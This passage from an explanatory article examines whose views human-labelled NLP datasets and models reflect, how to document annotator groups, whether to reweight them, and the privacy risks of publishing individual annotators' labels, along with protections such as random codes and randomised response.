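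Lai and colleagues stress that these men were the largest group in the annotator pool, though the next group had only two fewer people. The models did not learn from this pool's labels, so the group's size could not have brought them closer to it. If the gap is real, it comes from pretraining, later training to follow instructions, or the prompt. It is not evidence about what a model learns from a particular set of annotators.

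### Asking new people to label the same items

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) used a more direct method in *NLPositionality*. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to label 300 descriptions of behaviour for social acceptability or 300 texts for hate speech. They averaged each demographic group's labels on each item, then correlated these averages with a dataset's original labels or a model's predictions. The method does not require the original annotators' individual labels or overlap between those annotators and the volunteers.

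GPT-4's acceptability judgements correlated at 0.74 with those of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and at 0.47 with those of people from African and Islamic countries. The original labels in the acceptability dataset correlated at 0.76 and 0.54 with the same two groups. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

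Part of the gap reflects the number of volunteers. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 labels per item, and people from African and Islamic countries gave about one. An average of 28 labels is far less noisy than a single label. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one label and $m$ is the number of labels per item, noise reduces the correlation to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

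Volunteers from English-speaking countries agreed with each other at a reliability of 0.51. At that reliability, a correlation of 0.76 for 28 labels would fall to 0.55 for one label, even if both groups had identical views. The observed correlation was 0.54, almost exactly the same. But sample size can't explain everything, because people from Baltic countries gave only 140 labels in total and still had a correlation of 0.73.

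Santy and colleagues also observe that datasets tend to align with the people who labelled them, but the match is loose. Most of the acceptability dataset's original annotators were in their thirties, yet its labels correlated more strongly with volunteers in their twenties (0.74) than with those in their thirties (0.66).

Comparisons across datasets also give mixed results. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, compared two language models with about 220,000 human labels from five datasets. The models agreed more with white than with Black annotators throughout, but differences between other groups disappeared or reversed across datasets. The annotator's gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model matched an individual label (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no improvement in fit). Adding the difficulty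 of the text, the annotator's severity and agreement within the annotator's group raised this to 0.213. Some of that increase is automatic, because the researchers calculated severity and agreement from the same labels they compared the models with.

### Changing the labels, then changing the model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on whose labels it is trained on. They collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, then fine-tuned seven language models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings gave replies that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings made replies 4.9 points more emotionally aware than training on conservatives' ratings.

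The labels affected the models, but the models didn't simply reproduce each group's average rating. Liberals had rated the original replies as less emotionally aware than conservatives had, yet models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the scores, so they also depend on how it measures emotional awareness, though its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

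The method of merging ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Averaging everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 22.9 points compared with an untrained model, while majority voting reduced it by 15.8. That 7.1-point difference is twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Both methods leave at most one rating per reply, so the larger reduction from averaging did not come from keeping several ratings for each reply. However, majority voting may have excluded some replies because of ties.

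In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave different models the same labels. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The researchers built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and training settings. Each model then scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The language models they were built from already differed in the same way.

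With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences from another collection, and even then reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the annotators' judgements were the same for every model.

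Labels can therefore shift a model's position, but how far and in which direction also depends on the model's pretraining, the amount of data, the regularisation and how developers merge disagreements between annotators. A developer who has found a dominant view among the annotators still has to test the finished model to learn whether its outputs reflect that view.

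## How can the findings be recorded in a dataset's documentation?

People who download a dataset usually depend on what its developers wrote down about the annotators. Developers can use several standard formats to record this information. A data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, has a section on the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class and training. A datasheet, a longer questionnaire by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, covers a dataset's origin and uses, including who collected the data and how much they were paid. A model card describes a finished model's intended uses and performance, and has no separate section on annotators.

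*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a documentation format designed for crowd work. Developers answer questions about five stages, from wording the task and choosing annotators to releasing and maintaining the dataset. In an earlier version of this advice, Denton and colleagues recommend publishing summary statistics on the annotators' backgrounds and, where possible, individual labels. They also recommend looking for systematic disagreements between demographic groups.

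A developer could follow all this advice and still miss a disagreement that cuts across demographic groups. Dev and Eli, the two annotators from the first example who always called swearing toxic, might differ in age, gender and country. Cambo and Gergle see a related gap in datasheets and model cards. These list developers' decisions, but it is hard to tell from them whose social position a model represents.

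Many developers don't provide even basic information about their annotators. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 survey by Frenda and colleagues in which only a few datasets with disaggregated labels included information about annotators' identities, although developers have released more since. European law does little to change this. The European Commission's 2025 template for summarising the training data of general-purpose models is organised by source, such as public datasets, scraped websites and user data, and has no heading about annotators.

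### A sample entry

The entry below is for an invented dataset of 24,000 forum comments. Five people labelled each comment as toxic or not toxic.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Annotators | 400 adults from a crowdsourcing platform, 240 in the UK and 160 in India. They worked in March 2026, earned £12 an hour and labelled 300 comments each on average. |
| Question | "Would this comment make you want to leave the discussion?" We asked for personal reactions and rejected nobody's work for disagreeing with others. |
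| Published label | The majority of five labels, with equal weights. |
| Groups found | Group A has 148 annotators (37%) and Group B has 92 (23%). Only 4 of 999 shuffled versions of the data produced groups at least as distinct. |
| No group | 160 annotators (40%). |
| Stability | We grouped the annotators again using the other half of their comments. Of the 240 in a group, 187 (78%) landed in the same one. Chance would give 32%. |
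| Comments that divide the groups | Swearing aimed at nobody: A called 61% toxic, B 18% and the remaining annotators 40%. Insults aimed at the reader: 88%, 84% and 86%. |
| Background | Women make up 52% of A and 49% of B (95% interval for the difference: −10 to +16 points). |
| What not to infer | Any annotator's gender, country, politics or motives, or how common either view is among the public. |

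The first line matters because the country and the platform affect who does the work. Díaz and colleagues cite research showing that over 60% of US crowd workers are women, while in most of the world the majority are men. They also describe a study showing that training can matter. Medical experts were more likely than others to mark a text as stating a medical relation when it didn't, because they already knew the relation was real.

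Readers need the exact question annotators were asked to interpret the groups of annotators. They also need the rules for rejecting work, since 94% of crowd workers in a survey cited by Díaz and colleagues had experienced rejected or unpaid work. Workers who find a task ambiguous often try to guess what the requester wants, so members of a group could share that guess rather than a view of their own.

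The groups have letters for names because a name such as "the civility group" would present an interpretation as a finding. The comparison with shuffled data gives a p-value of 0.005, so chance is a poor explanation for the groups. The next line gives the number of annotators in no group. Without it, readers might assume that A contains 62% of all annotators (148 of the 240 in groups) when it contains only 37%. Cambo and Gergle's algorithm left 27% of the Wikipedia annotators outside the two main clusters. They accept leaving some annotators out because the remaining clusters are more consistent.

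The stability line needs a chance figure for comparison. If the two halves of an annotator's comments were unrelated, members of A would land in A again 37% of the time and members of B in B 23% of the time. The average, weighted by group size, is 32%. However, all the labels date from the same month, so the 78% doesn't show whether the groups would still exist a year later.

The figures for swearing and insults should come from comments that weren't used to form the groups. The two groups nearly agree about insults, so group A isn't simply stricter about everything. The line on background is meant to keep readers from taking 52% and 49% as proof that gender is irrelevant. The interval allows for a gap of up to 16 points, so the data rule out only a large difference.

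The last line follows from the others. Even a clear link between gender and group membership would be weak evidence about any one annotator, and people who sign up to a crowdsourcing platform are not a random sample of the public.

Software could fill in most of these numbers automatically. But Cambo and Gergle note that the researchers who invented datasheets advise against automating them, because filling them in is meant to make developers reflect on what they did. Someone also still has to read the disputed comments to find out what the groups disagree about.

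### Asking annotators about their position

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object to inferring an annotator's position from labels at all. They name fingerprinting and position mining among the methods that treat annotators as objects of prediction and give them no say in what their labels mean. They also criticise demographic questionnaires for treating a person's position as the same for every item. Santy and colleagues, who used such a questionnaire, also call demographics a limited proxy.

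Their alternative is reflexive annotating, in which people label data and explain, as they go, how their background affects their judgement. The researchers tried it with 30 crowd workers and interviewed five of them afterwards for an hour each. The workers first stated their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a skincare product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with parts of their identity and wrote short explanations.

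The explanations contained information that neither a questionnaire nor a fingerprint would. One Black woman referred to her gender when judging the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when judging the skincare one. Some workers described the limits of their knowledge, such as having no first-hand experience of disability. One worker had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude people fluent in two languages.

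The tags were less reliable than the explanations. One worker wrote about people on low incomes who can't afford luxury products, but tagged the passage with her gender. Another highlighted a passage without saying whether she approved of it, and said in her interview that she had thought her opinion was obvious. A count of the tags alone would have misrepresented the first worker's point and missed the second worker's opinion.

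Reflection was also a burden for the workers. One found it emotional to remember his childhood, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. A third was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured that the platform would keep it private. Some wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision not to put in more effort. The task took 32 minutes on average. At the workers' pay of £9 an hour, this comes to £2.40 for each rated text, though some of that time was preparation that longer tasks would not need to repeat.

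The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the questions changed people's ratings. The researchers deliberately chose texts with obvious fairness problems, and the workers had listed parts of their identity only minutes before explaining their judgements, so it is not surprising that they mentioned their identity. People can also be wrong about why they chose a label. Cambo, who designed the fingerprint, saw no obvious connection between many of his own ratings and his values.

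A fingerprint can reveal a habit across hundreds of comments that the annotator has never noticed, but it may take the annotator's explanation to learn the reason for a label. A developer could use fingerprints to find the comments that divide annotators, then ask a few from each group, and some from neither, to explain their labels. This would fit Arzberger and colleagues' suggestion to save reflexive annotating for high-stakes or contested cases.

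### Does reflection change the labels?

Another study, *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), did have a comparison group. The researchers recruited 104 people in the US and Canada to rate how harmful short posts were on a five-point scale. The 30 synthetic posts were split equally between immigration, religion and gender, and each person rated the ten posts on one theme. The researchers chose posts without slurs that people with relevant experience might read differently from others.

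Before rating the posts, 60 participants read about a fictional local conflict and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot asked up to five questions about their own lives, and a language model then turned the answers into a first-person story of at least 120 words, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 participants skipped these steps. Both groups explained every rating in writing and rated how relevant their identity or experience had felt.

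| Measure | With the interview | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 | 0.029 |
| Relevance of identity or experience (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 | 0.041 |
| Spread of harm ratings per post (bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 | 0.011 |
| Median time for the session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes | 0.010 |

Munir and colleagues measured the spread of ratings by their entropy:

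$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log_2 p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is the share of people who gave the post rating $\ell$. The entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 if the five ratings are equally common. The interview therefore made ratings harsher on average and also more varied. The researchers take the greater variety as evidence that participants weren't simply giving the answers they thought the study wanted, because that should have made their ratings more alike.

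The explanations changed too. Two people coded 240 of them, from 24 participants, and found that 51% of those given after the interview drew on the participant's own experience, membership of a group or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 21% of those given without it. References to lived experience increased most among people recruited for *not* having the experience most relevant to their theme. They often drew on something else, such as their class or the region where they grew up.

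Munir and colleagues conclude that positionality is more like a state that the task can activate than a fixed trait. The experiment is consistent with this idea but can't establish it, because it compared different people and didn't have anyone rate the same posts before and after an interview.

Some of the measured effects are also weaker than they appear in the table. The immigration posts went to 60% of the interviewed group but only 45% of the comparison group, and participants without an interview found these posts more relevant to themselves than the others. If both groups had seen the same mix of themes, the difference in relevance would shrink from 0.41 to about 0.33 points. The original difference had a p-value of 0.041, so the smaller one might no longer be significant. The difference in harm ratings would hardly change.

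The evidence for greater variety is also mixed. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.103 to 0.001 for religion and from 0.130 to 0.031 for gender, but rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for immigration, which over half of the participants worked on. The researchers rule out carelessness because the interviewed participants wrote explanations just as long and spent about as much time per post. But careful people can also be unsure what to answer, and without repeat ratings, we can't tell how much of the added variety would last.

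The chatbot may have shaped the results too. The researchers checked 12 stories, and five included something the conversation didn't support, such as an added emotion or a stronger claim. Two of the 12 participants ended all ten explanations with the same sentence. Munir and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and expect smaller effects on ordinary posts, since they chose unusually divisive ones. They also warn that developers could use this kind of interview to produce the labels they want. Documentation should include whatever annotators read or discussed before they started labelling, because it may shift their ratings by a third of a point.

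### Giving a group less weight

Once developers know that annotators hold different positions, they have to decide whether to weight all annotators' labels equally. Cambo and Gergle give the example of a group that systematically labels comments in African American English as toxic. They suggest that developers might give this group's labels less weight or ignore them, and record the decision in a model card or in a statement for the engineers who will use the model.

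With weights, the share of "toxic" votes for comment $d$ is

$$s_d = \frac{\sum_a w_a\, y_{ad}}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where $w_a$ is the weight of annotator $a$ and $y_{ad}$ is 1 if that person called the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three members of the group call a friendly comment toxic and two other annotators disagree. With equal weights, the share is 0.6 and the comment counts as toxic. If each of the three has a weight of 0.5, the share is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43, and the comment counts as harmless.

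The argument for doing this is that equal weights are also a choice. If the group is large enough to win most votes on such comments, a moderation system trained on the result will remove harmless posts by people who use the dialect. Cambo and Gergle fear that this could systematically silence an entire culture.

A developer would first have to check that the group is reacting to the dialect and not to something else in the comments. The developer could write the same message in African American English and in standard American English, then show different versions to different members of the group. If they are equally strict about both, they are strict in general. If they object only to the dialect version, the developer has no reason to discard their labels for threats or spam, and could give their labels less weight only on comments in the dialect. Annotators who know the dialect could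 also relabel those comments.

The same tool lets developers remove views they merely dislike. In the invented dataset, annotators labelled comments with swearing aimed at nobody "toxic" 43% of the time. If five random annotators label each comment, and all these comments are equally provocative, a majority will call 37% of them toxic. Removing Group A lowers that share to 19%, while removing Group B raises it to 50%. A company could choose a lenient or a strict moderation system this way without changing any labels, and still describe the result as the judgement of human annotators.

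Developers already have a lot of influence before the labelling starts. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that the instructions reflect the requesters' values and that annotators seldom have a way to challenge them. In practice, whoever pays for the labels decides what the categories mean. Reweighting lets the same people control the outcome again, after they have seen who disagrees with them.

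Cambo and Gergle recommend transparency, but admit that researchers could use the complexity of these methods to hide unwelcome results. Readers can learn from a sentence in a model card that a group lost influence, but they can't judge the effect from it. It would help more if developers set the rule for reducing weights before looking at the groups, and published the labels with and without the adjustment.

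### Why do the annotators' labels count?

Whether a developer may overrule a group of annotators depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne developed them for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they also apply to toxicity labels.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to more cases than the designers have time for. Under evidence, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, their decision carries weight because of who they are, much as a legislature's does, even if the designers believe it is mistaken. Coyne thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

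| Role of the annotators | When may a developer reduce a group's weight? |
|---|---|
| Extension | Whenever the group departs from what the designers would have said |
| Evidence about a fact | When there is independent reason to think the group is unreliable on this kind of item |
| Evidence about a community's views | When the group is larger among the annotators than in the community |
| Authority | Only under rules that applied before the annotators decided, such as a protection for minorities |

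(The table applies Coyne's distinction to down-weighting, which he doesn't discuss in this form.)

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a clear historical example of extension. According to Coyne, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They ranked answers themselves and turned down prospective labellers whose rankings agreed with theirs less than 75% of the time, though this was a soft cut-off. The screening fit their stated goal, but a fingerprint analysis of the remaining labellers would have underestimated how much people disagree, because many of those who disagreed had been screened out. An entry about groups of annotators should therefore mention any selection of this kind.

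Anthropic's researchers took a different approach in a 2022 paper that Coyne classifies as evidence. They mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and they did not filter the workers by agreement. Removing a group afterwards for having an unusual idea of harm would have defeated the purpose of letting workers decide.

Coyne also warns about companies that claim one role for their annotators and use them in another. If a company selects people who agree with it and then presents their labels as the public's view, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control. He compares this to what philosophers call "agency laundering". If the instructions don't make clear to annotators which role they have, one may apply what she thinks is company policy while another gives his own opinion.

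*Jury learning*, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues, shows how hard it is to give annotators real authority. It predicts how each annotator would label a comment, and the developer chooses which people or groups sit on a simulated jury. Coyne counts this as authority because it concerns who should decide. But a developer who can change the jury after seeing its verdicts gives up little power.

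For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating labels as evidence about a community's standards. Developers who follow this recommendation can't remove Group A for being strict, because strict people are part of the community. They can correct the group's share of the dataset, but only if they know how common its view is outside the dataset. They can find the number of women in a country from a census, but nobody has counted the people who object to swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

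For African American English, whether to give a group of annotators less weight depends on the question the developer asked. If the question was whether the writer insulted anyone, an annotator who mistakes a friendly expression for an insult has made a factual error, and giving less weight to a group that keeps making this error improves the evidence. If the question was whether typical users would find the comment offensive, some users' prejudice against the dialect is part of the correct answer, so reducing the group's weight would make the estimate less accurate. A developer has good reason to refuse to moderate by that standard, but the documentation should present the refusal as the developer's own decision.

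## What does a fingerprint expose about the annotators?

Disaggregated labels let outsiders check whose views a dataset reflects, but they also record how individual annotators judge. Suppose Dev labels every comment that contains swearing as toxic and has worked on two public datasets, under the code A17 in one and K52 in the other.

Re-identification would mean finding out that A17 is Dev. A former colleague who knew he had worked on the dataset, and that he was the only annotator over 70, could do this from the published ages. Linking would mean finding out that A17 and K52 are the same person, even without learning his name. If one dataset gives his age and the other his country, the linked record has both, which makes him easier to identify. Attribute inference would mean guessing something he didn't disclose, for example guessing that he is religious from how strictly he labels swearing.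 Such guesses are often wrong, because labels are weak evidence of group membership, but an employer or a government could still act on them.

Annotators can sometimes be re-identified from their demographic answers, without a fingerprint. Cambo and Gergle mention that only one annotator in the Wikipedia toxicity data gave their gender as "other". Anyone who knew that a friend had worked on the task and would have given that answer could find the friend's entire record.

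### The codes that led to Amazon profiles

The best-documented exposure of annotators came from their ID codes, not their labels. Amazon Mechanical Turk identifies workers to requesters (the people who post tasks) by a 14-character code. In 2013, Matt Lease and colleagues from six universities discovered that Amazon used the same code for a worker's activity elsewhere on Amazon. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, a web search for the code often turned up a worker's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a name and photograph. Amazon's staff told Lease they would probably try to educate workers about the link rather than break it.

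*Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (Lease, 2013) advised researchers not to post workers' Mechanical Turk codes online and noted that some workers had explicitly asked them not to. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 paper that still published a chart ranking its workers and identifying them by these codes.

Developers can prevent this leak by replacing the platform's codes with random ones. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) describes a dataset of judgements about which faces look alike, and its developers replaced the codes before publishing it. However, a random code still connects all of one person's labels, so anyone can build that person's fingerprint. Some requesters also know who a worker is without searching for a code. As Shmueli and colleagues point out, workers who contact a requester through Mechanical Turk reveal their email addresses.

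### What workers know and fear

In *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (2017), Xia, Wang and colleagues surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers, mostly in the US and India. In answers to open questions, 12.9% said they were worried about someone discovering their identity, and 4.4% (about 19 people) said it had happened to them. These figures probably understate the concern, because they include only workers who raised the issue unprompted.

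One worker in Venezuela feared that someone could use his code to combine all the surveys he had completed into a profile. Another listed the questions he had answered on sex, race and income, and said, "add them up and someone knows you better than your wife." Only 1.8% of respondents raised profiling as a concern, though, and nobody reported experiencing it. Profiling is hard for a worker to notice, so we can't infer how often it happens from the lack of reports.

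Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, received about 150 usable responses to a later survey. About half of the workers knew about the codes but hadn't changed their behaviour because of them. Almost 80% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt it violated their privacy. For questions about age, 52% answered untruthfully, and for questions about gender, 41.5% did.

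These lies also make it harder to find out whether labels reflect social position. Suppose that an annotator pool is half men and half women, and that 20% of each give the wrong gender. If women's ratings are really 0.2 points higher than men's, the difference in the data will be only 0.12. The survey doesn't measure what share of answers in a typical dataset are false, since someone who has lied about their age once may usually answer truthfully.

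### How far the Netflix case applies

In 2006, Netflix published film ratings from almost half a million customers, with codes in place of names. Two years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that knowing a few of a customer's ratings and their dates, even approximately, was often enough to pick out that customer's record. They matched some of the records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database.

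Their method gives more weight to rarely rated films, since many people have rated the popular ones. It accepts a match only if the best candidate is well ahead of the next, which it measures by

$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sigma}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest similarity scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the candidates' scores.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents can do the same without a specially designed method. They drew 1,000 customers from the Netflix data and gave an agent two ratings from one customer. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they changed each rating by a star half the time and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. An agent based on GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time, and one based on Claude 4.5 did so in 53% of cases. The older method was right 56% of the time when it allowed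 dates to differ by two weeks, and 60% when it allowed three. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

The task was easier than a real attack because the customer was always among the 1,000 candidates. But the agents had only general instructions, so the experiment still shows that re-identification takes less expertise than it used to.

Many people publish film reviews under their own names that can be compared with their Netflix ratings, but hardly anyone publishes their toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. An outsider who has Dev's labels therefore usually has no named record to compare them with. One exception is a requester who has a worker's email address and labels from an earlier task. Cambo and Gergle also suggest that members of a development team annotate data and compare their fingerprints. This could start a good discussion, but it would give an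 employer a named record of each colleague's judgements.

No published study appears to have measured how often an attacker could re-identify or link annotators from their labels alone. The closest case may be one that involved survey answers rather than labels. Xia and colleagues cite a study in which Kandappu and colleagues showed that requesters on CrowdFlower, where the Wikipedia labels were collected, could gradually uncover workers' identities through a series of surveys.

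### The tension in the method

The Netflix attack compared ratings of the same films, but two labelled datasets usually have no items in common. An outsider could still compare people across datasets, because fingerprints don't need common items. The outsider would fit one topic model to both collections of comments, calculate the proportion of comments each person labelled toxic in each topic, and look for the closest match. This would work best if annotators in both datasets answered the same question on the same scale.

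Position mining depends on groups of annotators with similar fingerprints. Linking needs a distinctive fingerprint, so members of these groups are partly protected from it. Annotators with consistent but unusual views may face the greatest privacy risk, yet their views are likely to be missing from the published positions because clustering algorithms tend to leave them out.

A simple model shows how the danger depends on the number of annotators. Suppose that the similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve, and that the score for two fingerprints of the same person comes from an equally wide curve whose centre is $d$ standard deviations higher. If the person is in both datasets, the probability that the true match has the highest score among $N$ candidates is

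$$P = \int \varphi(x - d)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of strangers who score below $x$. The classifier that recognised one of four annotators 96.4% of the time from fifty explained labels would correspond to a $d$ of about 3.1. With the same $d$, an attacker would be right 45% of the time among 1,000 candidates and 32% of the time among 3,591, the number of annotators in the Wikipedia data. Random guessing would be right 0.03% of the time.

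Without the explanations, $d$ would probably be much lower. With a $d$ of 1, the attacker would be right less than 1% of the time among 3,591 people. Nobody has measured $d$ for fingerprints from two separate datasets, so the real risk is unknown. An attacker would also have to handle people who are in only one of the datasets, because their closest match is always someone else.

### Should developers publish individual labels?

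Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish each annotator's labels, "preferably in an anonymous fashion", and let users decide whether and how to merge them. They also want developers to publish annotators' backgrounds when they can do so responsibly, though they admit this is tricky. Outside researchers such as Cambo and Gergle couldn't compare annotators without the individual labels.

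Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for medical images in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*. They did not measure the risk, but they argue that it is usually low if the codes are random and the data contain only loose information about times and institutions, because re-identifying anyone would take a lot of prior knowledge and effort. They also want a data-protection assessment and a release agreement that forbids misuse.

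Their argument applies less well to crowd workers who label hate speech. Medical annotators are usually professionals who have given informed consent, and their opinion of an X-ray doesn't reveal their politics. Re-identification could still embarrass a doctor who often misses fractures, especially if only three doctors labelled the images. Judgements about hate speech can indicate political orientation, as Shmueli and colleagues note. The argument also relies on re-identification being laborious, and AI agents are making it easier.

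The case for releasing background information is weakest for small groups. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had 1,481 annotators, including four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, two people of Middle Eastern background and one non-binary person. The researchers left out groups of fewer than 50 people because they had too little data on them. Publishing such a rare trait next to someone's labels therefore adds almost nothing to a comparison of groups, but could be enough to identify the person.

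Written explanations need more caution than labels. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as medium for subjective labelling and high for tasks where people write text. Ko and colleagues took 40 search histories that AOL had published in 2006 with the names removed, and gave them to an AI agent with web access. The agent identified ten of the people, and the researchers confirmed each identity from public sources. They had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the success rate would be lower for typical users. But an annotator who explains a label by describing their disability, childhood and home town provides similar clues. Developers who collect explanations could publish the labels openly and let researchers apply to read the text.

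### Protections and what they cost

Developers can give each annotator a new random code for every dataset. This stops outsiders from joining the records by code, though they can still compare fingerprints. It also stops researchers from checking whether the same person judges the same way a year later. If the datasets have no items in common, researchers also can't use shared annotators to put everyone's severity on a single scale.

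Removing annotator codes does not prevent fingerprinting if detailed background information stays in the dataset. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used toxicity ratings that had no annotator codes but included annotators' answers about race, gender, education, politics, religion, parenthood and online habits. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person. The researchers could therefore use each set of answers as a code, and an outsider could do the same to build fingerprints.

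Coarser categories make people harder to single out. For example, three questions with two possible answers each divide annotators into at most eight groups. But coarser categories also hide differences between people in the same category. If a developer merges several small ethnic groups into "other", nobody can see whether the majority regularly outvotes one of them.

Another option is to publish only summaries of groups. Picking out one of 3,591 people takes about 11.8 bits of information, or nearly 12 halvings of the pool. Knowing whether someone belongs to Cluster 0, Cluster 1 or neither provides only 1.5 bits on average. But readers who have only the summaries can't repeat the clustering, try a different number of topics or compare the groups with shuffled data. Losing these checks is serious because the method's clusters may reflect severity or the compression. The developer could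 partly make up for this by running other researchers' code on the private labels and publishing the results.

Even summary totals can reveal how one person labelled. Suppose a group's total of toxic labels is 900 in the first version of a dataset and 868 after one member withdraws. Anyone who compares the versions learns that this person called 32 comments toxic. Developers can avoid this by not updating summaries for one person at a time, or by adding a little random noise to the totals.

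Fleisig and colleagues tested whether less intrusive questions could replace those about identity. They compared how well a model predicted each annotator's offensiveness ratings (from 0 to 4) when given different information about the annotators.

| Information about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Online preferences and experiences | 0.79 |
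| Both | 0.69 |
| Race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.79 |

Annotators' preferences predicted their ratings as well as demographics did, so a developer who only wants to predict ratings may not need to ask about identity. Small differences in prediction error may not mean much, because a model given only the annotator's gender had a higher error (1.0) than one given nothing about the annotator. But answers to preference questions don't show whether the majority outvotes women or Black annotators. The questions aren't always harmless either, since one asked whether the person had been a target of toxic content.

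The shortest set of questions reduced the risk but didn't remove it. On average, 31 annotators gave each possible combination of answers, but the standard deviation was 142, so a few combinations were very common and many others must have had far fewer than 31 people.

### Adding noise to the labels

With local differential privacy, annotators randomly change some of their answers before sending them, so even the developer never sees the originals. *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2018) applies this to crowd work. Changing one true answer can multiply the probability of any published result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

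The simplest version is randomised response. For a question with two answers, the annotator sends the true answer with probability $p$ and the opposite one otherwise, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that Dev labels 40 comments with swearing, calls 32 of them (80%) toxic, and uses a $p$ of 0.75. His $\varepsilon$ is ln 3, or about 1.1 per label. On average, 26 of the labels he sends (65%) will be "toxic". Since everyone knows $p$, a researcher can correct the published share $q$:

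$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{q - (1 - p)}{2p - 1} = \frac{0.65 - 0.25}{0.5} = 0.8$$

The estimate is right on average, but for one person with 40 labels it is typically off by about 14 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell Dev from someone who called half of the comments toxic. For a group of 100 annotators with 40 labels each, the typical error falls to 1.4 points. Randomised response therefore seems to suit position mining, because it keeps group estimates accurate while obscuring how any one person labels.

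However, this $\varepsilon$ protects each label separately, and the protection weakens with each additional label. Someone who called all 40 comments toxic would send about 30 toxic labels, while someone who called none toxic would send about 10. Anyone could tell the two apart without knowing which labels were true. Over 40 labels, the total $\varepsilon$ is 44, which gives practically no protection for a general habit. To bring the total down to 1.1, $p$ would have to be about 0.507, barely better than a coin toss. The estimate of one person's share of toxic labels would then be off by more than 500 percentage points, and even the average of 100 people would be off by 58. A fingerprint summarises a person's habits over many labels, so noise strong enough to hide those habits also makes the fingerprint useless.

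Which items someone answered can also be sensitive, for example if a task was only for people with a certain illness. Filling the gaps with random labels could hide this, but it would swamp the real labels when most are missing. In one dataset that Sun and colleagues describe, 825 workers rated an average of 70 out of about 11,000 documents, so less than 1% of the average worker's published labels would be for documents they had rated. Sun and colleagues developed a method that handles such gaps better, but it aims to recover one true answer per item, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it preserves differences between annotators.

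### Consent and the law

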